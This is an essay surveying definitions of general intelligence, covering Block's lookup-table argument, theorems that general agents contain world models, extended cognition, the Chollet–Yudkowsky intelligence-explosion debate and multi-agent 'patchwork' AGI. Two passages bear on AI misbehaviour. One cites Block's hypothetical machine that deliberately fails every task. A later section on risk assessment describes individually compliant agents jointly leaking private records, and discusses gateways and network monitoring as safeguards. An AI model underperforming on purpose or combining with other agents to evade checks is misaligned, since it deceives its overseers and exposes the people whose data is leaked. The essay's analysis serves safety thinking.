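Neural networks add and multiply large arrays of numbers, and a single number need not designate anything. Yet Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have broad abilities in reasoning, tool use and interactive problem solving. If these networks are not physical symbol systems, their success is evidence against the hypothesis's claim that such systems are necessary for general intelligence.

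The same success supports the "sufficient" half of the hypothesis. Neural networks run on general-purpose computers, so a well-organised physical symbol system can do whatever they do. This supports the hypothesis as worded more than the research programme behind it, which relied on searching through symbolic expressions.

One way to defend the "necessary" half is to count the numbers in a computer's memory as symbols. But as *Physical symbol system* explains, the hypothesis then means only that intelligence can be digitised. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau remark that, on this reading, only a dualist or some other kind of mystic would deny the "sufficient" half.

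A better defence is to look for symbols in what the network does. The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during ARC-AGI-3 games, such as "P=(24,20)", fit Newell and Simon's definition of designation if the model's later moves depended on them. A language model that writes a program and runs it also interprets an expression in their sense. These examples show that successful networks sometimes use symbols, but not that general intelligence requires them, because much of a network's computation takes place between one written word and the next, and nobody has shown that all of it is symbolic. The "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's claim therefore remains open, while the "sufficient" half is nearly a truism for anyone who thinks a computer could do whatever a brain does.

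### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of successful behaviour guarantees intelligence. He defended "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

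Block's target is an improved version of the Turing test. Block thinks that the human judges in the original test are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked to be alone with a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist. Block therefore removes the judge and considers a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The argument against this definition has six steps:

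1. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite.
2. A large enough team could in principle list every such conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could use this list to converse. After each remark, it would find a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and type the next line.
4. For an hour, this machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.
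5. The machine has no intelligence.
6. Therefore this capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

The first four steps are hard to dispute as claims about logical possibility. Block also extends them beyond conversation. A being whose senses have limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different sequences of stimuli in a given time, so a robot with a large enough table could match everything a person would do.

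Most of the dispute is about step 5. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of the player's own intelligence.

Block's conclusion is much weaker than the physical symbol system hypothesis. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals but whose minds work on different engineering principles, and argues that it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Psychologism excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as a very simple search through an enormous memory. Block admits that he cannot specify the "richness" that such a search lacks, though he suggests it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. The argument therefore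 gives a reason to look inside an agent but does not provide an agent-centred definition.

### The size of the table

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a figure of $10^{400}$ for the table, which is the number of possible 100-word strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 words ($10{,}000^{100}$). Block mentions a rough estimate of $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences, assuming $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences.

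McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits each remark to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words. This still leaves about $10^{367}$ possible remarks at each turn. A table covering fifty turns would need about $10^{18{,}350}$ entries, although McDermott gives the total as $10^{17{,}500}$, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. McDermott estimates the volume of the observable universe at only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about $10^{-35}$ metres). If each cubic Planck length could hold one entry, a table that filled the universe would cover all strings of up to about 46 words.

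Block replies that the table need only be logically possible for the argument to work, because a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a definition that holds in every conceivable case. It has less force against a definition chosen for a practical purpose such as regulation, where misclassifying a machine larger than the universe would not matter. McDermott cites a similar defence of Turing by Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing only needed to claim that a machine thinks if it passes the test in the actual world.

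The table's size can also make behaviour better evidence of a machine's internal workings. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile Block's objection with the strong feeling that a machine passing the test would be intelligent. In a shorter summary, Shieber (2006) argues that the test can reveal whether a machine meets the extra conditions critics want, if we accept statistical rather than logical proof and make weak assumptions about what can physically exist. For example, a machine that replies sensibly in long, randomly chosen conversations cannot be using a complete table, so it must have some way of producing replies that nobody stored in advance.

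An incomplete lookup table is a more realistic worry. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises Block's argument as the possibility that the machine's behaviours "were just memorized". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts such memorization with processing the input "flexibly and efficiently". New questions help to distinguish the two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer to 13 × 12. The paper argues that the lookup-table view of language models is highly implausible in the cases it discusses, but it also notes that networks can store individual examples, so one model may remember some answers and work out others.

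Another way to make the table fail is to leave the length of the test open, since any finite table eventually runs out of replies. Block answers that people can't converse forever either, because they die. A critic could reply that human language abilities would have no limit if we had endless memory and never got tired or died. Block accepts this, but points out that the critic is now describing a person's internal mechanisms.

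### Whether the intelligence belongs to the makers

Block says that all the intelligence the table exhibits belongs to its programmers. This seems to imply that no machine could have intelligence of its own, because people design every intelligent machine. Block answers that if programmers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's is. But if the table makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there.

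In a footnote, Block adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. He therefore judges it unintelligent because the lookup is so simple. The programmers' role only explains how such a simple process can appear clever.

McDermott challenges the verdict by imagining a different origin for the table. Suppose that a computer program accurately models a person's mind and has whatever mental states such a program can have, leaving aside conscious experience. Compilers make programs faster without changing their results, for instance by replacing a loop that runs three times with three copies of the instruction inside it. McDermott argues that a long series of such changes could turn the model of the mind into the lookup table for a one-hour conversation. Its behaviour would stay the same throughout, and no single change seems large enough to remove its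 intelligence. McDermott concludes that we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, many small changes can add up to a large one, as when a person goes bald one hair at a time. Second, the conversion does more than rearrange the program, because to fill in each entry the compiler has to work out how the model would reply at that point in the conversation, which means doing the model's reasoning in advance. McDermott calls the conversion "perfectly mindless", but if the model thinks when it runs, the thinking probably happened while the compiler filled in the table. The table's intelligence would then still belong to its maker, which is now a program.

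McDermott's stronger point is that any computer that runs for an hour without repeating a state can be drawn as a tree that branches at every possible remark, whatever the computer does internally. In a tree with $10^{18{,}350}$ states, the number identifying any one state needs only about 61,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes. A machine may therefore contain no table even if we can write out its policy as one.

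### Definitions that require compactness

Another response is to build a limit on size or resources into the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a measure called intelligence density. For a table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each, it is

$$\frac{\log_2 m}{mb}.$$

A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits each scores about 0.001, and the table for 100-word strings scores about $10^{-400}$. Dowe and Hajek, whose proposal McDermott discusses, also want to require programs to compress information about the world. Chollet's measure is more lenient because it depends on the shortest program that could regenerate the table.

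The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a related amendment, which requires an intelligent system to avoid methods whose demands multiply with every extra step of a task. Block thinks this requirement is ambiguous. If a system only has to keep those demands manageable until the test ends, some variant of the table may pass. If it has to keep them manageable however long the task is, people may fail, since human thinking may also work only on short enough tasks. Block adds that the amendment would admit a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in their body, though such a machine arguably does not think.

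The particle example is less convincing than the table. The simulation would reproduce every physical step of your thinking in some form, and Block admits that this part of the case is incomplete.

Block also objects that the amendment accepts psychologism, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He is right, and the amended definition, like Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence, is not purely environment-centred. But the concession is small, because neural networks, symbol systems and Martian brains could all be compact enough, and a limit on size does not favour any of them.

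### World models and general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals in an environment, its policy contains accurate information about how that environment works.

The information concerns transition probabilities. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, that probability is 0.7. Richens and colleagues call any approximation of these probabilities with a limited error a world model. Their proof makes several assumptions:

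- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- The transition probabilities do not change over time.
- Some series of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent's policy takes a goal as well as a history, and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

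The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible chance:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

Under the regret bound, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The bound does not penalise an agent for failing at something no agent could do.

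### How to recover the model

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals, much as one could infer someone's opinion of a horse from their bets. Suppose the robot has to push the sticky door ten times. Its first action commits it to one of two goals, either opening the door at most $r$ times or opening it more than $r$ times.

If each push works with probability 0.7, an optimal robot chooses "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 6 and "at most $r$" from 7 upwards. Someone who sees the choice switch at 7 can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

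More pushes mean more sub-goals, so deeper goals produce better estimates. For an estimate $\hat{P}$ of a true probability $P$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.5.

| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
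| 201 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Making the goals about four times as deep halves the maximum error. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. The model can still be inaccurate for rare events. With a depth of 201 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.01 has a maximum error of about 0.01, so the model might give it a probability of zero.

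Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. If a robot only has to open a door at the next step, it needs to know only which button is most likely to work. It would press that button whether its chance of working was 60% or 90%, so the robot's choices cannot reveal the probability.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals and therefore broke the regret bound. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the result does not require an agent to be competent at every goal, at least in a small artificial environment.

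### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and cannot see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

Randomness can hide what an agent knows. An agent that knew nothing about the door could toss a coin to choose between the two door options and still succeed at least half as often as the best policy. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. The error still approaches zero as the goals get deeper, but the guarantee is weaker.

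The theorem also holds if the agent cannot see which state it is in, even when all the states look the same. Only the agent's first choice requires any knowledge. After that it can move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually push the door often enough.

But the goals refer to the true states, and an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, the best policies would not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those probabilities from the agent's choices. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer.

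Another of Cifuentes's theorems requires only goals with two alternatives, such as opening the door once or failing to open it three times in a row. If an optimal agent prefers the single success, the probability of opening the door on each attempt is at least about 0.32, the value at which $p = (1-p)^3$. Changing the lengths of the two sequences narrows the estimate. An agent less general than the one in the original theorem must therefore also have a world model.

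### What the theorem says about architecture

Newell and Simon claimed that general intelligence requires a particular kind of machine. Under the theorem, any machine that meets the assumptions and succeeds widely must have a particular kind of information, which is contained in its policy. Two agents with the same policy therefore have the same world model in this sense, even if one is a neural network and the other searches through symbols.

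The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations of it. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if "model-free" means that an agent's policy lacks the information a world model would contain. But the theorem does not imply that the agent has a separate simulator that it consults before acting. Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that a policy can contain a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model for planning.

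The agent is described as having "learned" the model, but the proof concerns only the finished policy. Designers who already knew the probabilities could write the same policy by hand. "General" is also limited here to many goals in a single environment. According to earlier work by Richens and Everitt, an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment also needs a causal model, which requires more knowledge.

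### A lookup table that met the bound

A lookup table that satisfied the regret bound would contain a world model. For the ten pushes, it would have eleven entries for the first action, one for each $r$ from 0 to 10. The entries would be "more than $r$" up to 6 and "at most $r$" from 7 onwards. The point where they change would give the door's probability to within about 0.05, although the table never calculates with it.

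This does not refute Block, because an atlas also contains accurate information about the world, and nobody considers an atlas intelligent. But it does mean that a world model in this sense cannot be the "richness" that Block thinks the table lacks.

A stricter condition would concern how the agent uses the information. Some researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks alter a network's internal representation and check whether its behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Suppose we altered a robot's stored estimate for the sticky door from 0.7 to 0.2. A robot that plans with this estimate would change its bets, avoid routes through that door and perhaps look for a key. If the robot instead looked up its actions in a table, changing one entry would change only one action. This condition is agent-centred but compatible with many architectures.

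### A suitable interior without success

The theorem does not work in reverse, because an agent may have an accurate world model and still fail at its goals through bad planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure might then underestimate what the agent knows, whereas examining the agent's internal activity might reveal the missing information.

An agent can also fail because its actions have no effect on the outcome in its environment. Suppose a scientist is in a room where a lamp comes on at random half the time, whatever anyone does. If the goal is for the lamp to be on at the next step, the scientist and someone who acts at random both succeed half the time.

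A single barren room is not a serious problem for environment-centred definitions. Nobody could do better there, so both people meet the regret bound perfectly for this goal. If the definition covers a wide range of environments, the scientist will do better in most of the others, and the two people will tie only if the whole range is barren.

Someone with an agent-centred definition could insist that the scientist is more intelligent even then. This is plausible, but hard to explain without mentioning other environments. Looking for patterns and abandoning failed guesses are good habits because many environments have patterns to find, but these habits are wasted effort in a world of pure noise. Even Wang's definition, which gives credit for sensible attempts to adapt, needs a standard for what counts as sensible.

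Block's examples are harder for environment-centred definitions to handle. A paralysed person or a brain in a vat may think well but be unable to act. Block also describes a machine that is intelligent but believes that acting intelligently is against its interests. If it deliberately fails every task, it scores low however the tasks are weighted. We could give it credit for what it would do if it had different beliefs, but that requires facts about its internal states. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by assuming that every agent tries to maximise its reward. We cannot confirm that assumption from an agent's policy alone, because deliberate failure and incompetence can produce the same actions.

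## Where the agent ends: bodies, tools, culture and groups

Both kinds of definition need a line between the agent and its environment, because a policy consists of an agent's choices and a faculty is something inside the agent. The line seemed obvious for the robot in the maze, but it is harder to draw for a person with a notebook, a language model with a search engine, or a company. Moving the line can change how intelligent the agent is without changing anything in the world.

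### The ant and the notebook

Herbert Simon, Newell's co-author on the physical symbol system hypothesis, used the example of an ant on a beach in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). The ant's path has so many twists that an observer might credit it with a complicated plan. Simon argues that a few rules would be enough, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, because the twists come from the beach.

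Edwin Hutchins, in a passage quoted in *Distributed Cognition and how Ants Navigate* (2020), suggests watching a whole community of ants on a beach for months. If the ants leave scent trails to food, those born in the third month will find it much faster than those born in the first, even though their brains are the same. The colony has learned if the trails count as part of it, but if each ant ends at its body, the ants are no cleverer than before and the beach has become easier to search.

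The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised the same problem with Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. Suppose Otto has to find ten addresses in Manhattan, and finds nine with the notebook but only three without it. If Otto ends at his skin, the notebook is part of his environment, and a test that supplies it half the time gives him 60%. If it is part of Otto, he scores 90%, and taking it away injures him instead of making the test harder. Agent-centred definitions have the same difficulty because his memory is poor or good depending on whether it includes the notebook. How to interpret the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores similarly depends on whether the software that preserves its reasoning state is part of the agent.

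Simon's book treats human memory as an environment for thought. This leaves very little inside the agent, and shows that the boundary between agent and environment can reasonably be drawn somewhere other than the skin.

### An agent computed by its environment

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring abandon the assumption that an agent thinks outside the world it acts on. AIXI is an extreme case of that assumption, because no computer can run it. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" is more realistic, because it assumes the agent runs on a particular computer with, say, a hundredth of a second for each step. But nothing in Russell's environment can damage the computer or rewrite the agent's program.

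Orseau and Ring first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then alter or erase them. They then remove the separate computer, so that the environment runs the agent's code, much as physics runs a brain. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of each possible next state. If $u$ is the utility of a history and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, the value of a history so far is

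$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The formula has no separate actions or observations. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells with a "heart", a pattern that earns a utility of 1 for as long as it survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. If a bare heart has a 10% chance of destruction at each step, it lasts ten steps on average. A starting patch that detects and avoids gliders might reduce the chance to 1%, so its heart would last a hundred steps on average.

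Under this definition, thinking takes time and space, and agents can die or improve their own hardware. The limit on length also excludes a giant lookup table as a starting program. But the agent may have no clear boundary after the first step. Its cells mix with their neighbours, and the heart may drift from where it began. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that $\pi_t$ may then be only a window onto whatever part of the world determines the score. They also admit that we know too little about $\rho$, which for a real agent describes the universe.

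As with the tardigrades, survival alone is a poor sign of intelligence, since a thick wall might protect the heart better than any clever behaviour. Orseau and Ring's formula allows other utility functions, but whether a high value indicates general intelligence depends on which function we choose.

### Intelligence as a property of agents in contexts

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence does not belong to the agent alone. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A battery, a wire and a socket together have a disposition to light a bulb that none of them has separately. In the same way, they argue, the ability to find a museum belongs to Otto and Manhattan together. Even without the notebook he normally relies on, Otto gets there eventually because the street grid limits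 where he can wander. If he lost his phone in a forest, the same wandering would not get him back to his car.

To decide what belongs to the system, Barack and Jaegle look for the smallest set of parts that has the ability. This includes too much, such as the oxygen Otto needs to find the museum, so they exclude anything he also needs for many other types of task. That rules out oxygen, which he needs for tennis and algebra, but keeps the street grid as part of the system.

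This condition works badly for general-purpose tools. Language helps with almost every human task, so the condition should exclude it, as it does oxygen, yet Barack and Jaegle list language among the things a context can include. Otto's notebook would be part of the system if he used it for street directions, but might not be if he used it for everything. Barack and Jaegle accept that their conditions cover only central cases.

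They conclude that intelligence cannot be compared across contexts. Their example is Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with little effort and would beat Fred on a modern intelligence test, but Fred would do better on a test of foraging. Raising both in George's world would not settle who is more intelligent, because the patience that helped Fred through a long apprenticeship might be useless there.

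Environment-centred definitions already include part of this idea. In Legg and Hutter's formula, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is defined for a policy and an environment together. Barack and Jaegle disagree with Legg and Hutter's averaging over environments, because they regard any such average as one more particular task. They are right that the average depends on someone's choice of weights, but a task made up of thousands of different problems is still much broader than chess.

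Barack and Jaegle also conclude that AGI "in the strict sense" is impossible, because no system keeps its abilities in every context. They consider a system that beats the smartest human at everything people now do, and argue that comparing it with people as they are now would be unfair, because the technology behind it would also change the context in which people work. Even if they are right, such a system could still exist and do all those tasks, which is enough for most definitions of AGI. Their proposal is more useful as a rule that scores should be reported with a description of the tools and conditions behind them. Its drawback is that we cannot rank two agents until someone has chosen the tasks and contexts.

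### Agents that form over time

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that the usual definitions start with a finished agent that already has a goal. They are interested in how agents and goals arise, and they call that process "open-ended intelligence".

At first, many elements affect one another more or less at random, and by chance some interact more than others. If each interaction makes another more likely, groups form and become more distinct. At a gathering where people speak different languages, for example, they soon spend most of their time with those they understand. Some groups develop loops in which each part helps to sustain the others, as organs do. A goal can then arise as something the group keeps stable, such as body temperature.

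Weinbaum and Veitas suggest finding such groups by comparing how strongly the members of a set $X$ depend on one another with how strongly they depend on the rest of the population $P$:

$$\text{cluster index} = \frac{I(X)}{MI(X,\, P - X)}.$$

Both quantities are measured in bits. Suppose four traders each buy or sell every day, with equal probability. Ann and Ben always make the same choice, Cara and Dan always make the same choice, and the two pairs agree on three days out of four. For Ann and Ben, $I$ is 1 bit and $MI$ is 0.19 bits, so the index is about 5.3. For Ann and Cara, the index is only 0.1. The calculation therefore identifies Ann and Ben as a group without anyone having to define the group in advance.

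Ann and Ben are perfectly coordinated, but they can only buy together or sell together. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore combine coordination with a measure of how varied the group's behaviour is. They do not specify how to combine the two, so the theory gives no scores. They also concede that their measures leave out what the signals between elements mean, and that a process without a fixed goal is hard to predict or use.

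The theory covers how problems and problem-solvers come to exist, which the other definitions omit. However, Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that natural evolution deserves the name "General Intelligence" more than anything else. The fact that evolution produced intelligent beings does not show that evolution is itself intelligent, because a process need not have the properties of its products.

### Chollet's argument from culture

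Chollet's 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, which also contained the no-free-lunch argument, relied on the idea that intelligence extends beyond the individual. In the interview clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet objects that the idea of runaway self-improvement depends on an implicit definition of intelligence. The essay attributes to its supporters the view that intelligence is a property of individual brains or programs. Its argument against them runs roughly as follows:

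1. A brain develops human intelligence only within a human culture. Feral children do not develop it.
2. Most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions, outside any brain.
3. The environment, not the brain, currently limits what people achieve. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power.
4. No individual could build a human-level AI, although civilisation may. No single AI will build one better than itself either.
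5. When one part of a system improves, the other parts hold it back, so progress stays roughly linear.

Chollet compares improving a brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole production line to go faster.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky agrees that feral children need culture but denies that this shows how much of their intelligence would have come from culture. Children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favour brains that could develop without them. The visual cortex also needs light in childhood, but that does not mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. An engineer might design a mind with different needs.

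AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, is a counterexample to any general rule that a single system cannot overtake what a culture has accumulated. People built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and even the most talented player could not reinvent it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed every human player. Its success is weaker evidence about science or AI research, because Go has exact rules and a definite winner. A program can therefore play millions of games entirely on a computer, whereas a chemist often has to wait for an experiment.

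Yudkowsky also compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and none has built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate ever could. The most gifted people's brains are about the same size and design as everyone else's, so their achievements do not set a limit for a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Chollet could answer that culture accounts for much of the gap, since a human raised in the jungle doesn't build rockets either. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra. Both the brain and the culture are necessary, and neither comparison shows which of them limits progress now.

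Chollet claims that civilisation will always outdo an individual. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. Large groups of people can be inefficient, partly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts.

### What the bottleneck argument depends on

Only step 2 of Chollet's argument is about where intelligence is located. An experiment takes just as long whether or not we count a library as part of the scientist's mind. Steps 1, 3 and 5 are empirical claims about what minds need and what slows them down. Step 4 is an analogy between people and AI systems, so its strength depends on how similar they are. One difference is that developers can copy a program but not a person.

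We can state the disagreement about bottlenecks with a standard formula for partial speed-ups. Suppose a share $f$ of the time that research takes goes to things that faster thinking does not shorten, such as making chips, and the rest becomes $k$ times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}.$$

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster.

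| Share of time that thinking faster does not shorten | Overall speed-up when $k = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that only about 2% of the time goes to things other than thinking. If the true share were half, a thousandfold increase in the speed of thought would only double the rate of progress. The share can also change. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments, and argues that intelligent agents often find ways round a bottleneck. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, expects new bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy, even with a million times as many agents writing software. Vinding's objection would be just as strong if all intelligence were inside individual brains.

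The two sides also measure growth differently. Chollet considers scientific progress linear, while Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy. Both could be right, since an economy can grow exponentially while discoveries arrive at a steady rate. Showing that growth has a limit also doesn't show how far away the limit is. *The intelligence explosion revisited* argues that human organisations could control AI because the explosion would be constrained, but this follows only if the constraints take effect before AI becomes too powerful to control.

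### Generality in a group of systems

Eric Drexler agrees with Chollet that improvement need not happen inside a single agent, but expects that it could still be fast. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection of systems that each do a limited task such as translation or engineering design. The collection is general because some of its services build new ones for jobs that no existing system does. In the words of a slide in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". AI research also consists of tasks, so services can gradually automate it, and the technology can improve itself without any program rewriting its own code.

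Drexler separates learning from competence. A translation program may never learn anything after its release, while the system that develops it learns from the experience of all its copies. By Wang's definition, the program would have no intelligence, but the development system might have a great deal.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes and runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. The group may also pay people to do narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense if the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated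 the work.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and each of four agents can do a different 25. If tasks go to agents at random, the group succeeds 25% of the time, no better than one agent. If a program always picks the right agent, the group succeeds every time. The four agents have not changed, so the group's added generality comes from how they are connected.

We can score a group like any other agent under an environment-centred definition, as long as we can identify what the group observes and does. An agent-centred definition requires us to find the relevant feature in the group as a whole. This is easy enough for learning, since a group can store what its members discover, but harder for a faculty like abstraction if no member has it.

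### Which system to assess for risk

Testing the four agents separately would miss the change, because the results would be the same before and after the program that assigns tasks was added. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better coordinating program could cause a sudden jump of this kind. A risk assessment therefore has to cover the model along with its tools, stored memory and permissions, and the other agents it can call on.

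*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that a group can behave badly even if each agent obeys its own rules. Suppose one agent retrieves private records for a permitted purpose and another runs whatever code it receives. Each might pass a safety test alone, but together they could leak the records. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents that run code should only be able to reach agents with access to data through a monitored gateway. They still want individual agents tested, because a secure network can contain a dangerous agent.

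A company that sells an assistant can test the model with the tools it comes with, but it is harder to know what to test when agents from many companies meet in an open network and nobody has designed the group. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network for sudden improvements in problem-solving and for stable, tightly connected groups, which they call "intelligence cores". Weinbaum and Veitas's cluster index might help to find such groups, but it would also pick out Ann and Ben, who can only buy and sell. Investigators would still have to test what a group can do and keep track of its members, since agents can copy themselves, create others or disappear.

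One advantage of a patchwork, according to Tomašev and colleagues, is that messages between agents may be easier to inspect and restrict than reasoning inside a single model. But safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones, and the volume of messages could overwhelm human reviewers. Responsibility for harm is also hard to assign when no single agent made the whole decision. Tomašev and colleagues suggest following company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal person without first dividing the blame among its employees.

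## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether there is a threshold

In September 2026, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, or might have, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They offered no test that others could apply. Earlier that year, four researchers had argued that AI has general intelligence. A separate dispute is whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing. If it is, AGI arrives at a definite moment, perhaps with a sudden rise in ability.

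### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report of a briefing at which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman added that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Fortune (2026) reported that he also suggested the "AGI era" might begin with computer use, in which an AI operates a computer much as a person does.

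Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". It was the second time he had announced this that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

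Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web reports that he used OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans", while the AGI Society found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The phrase would do little to settle whether AGI has arrived, because it leaves open which humans and tasks to use for the comparison.

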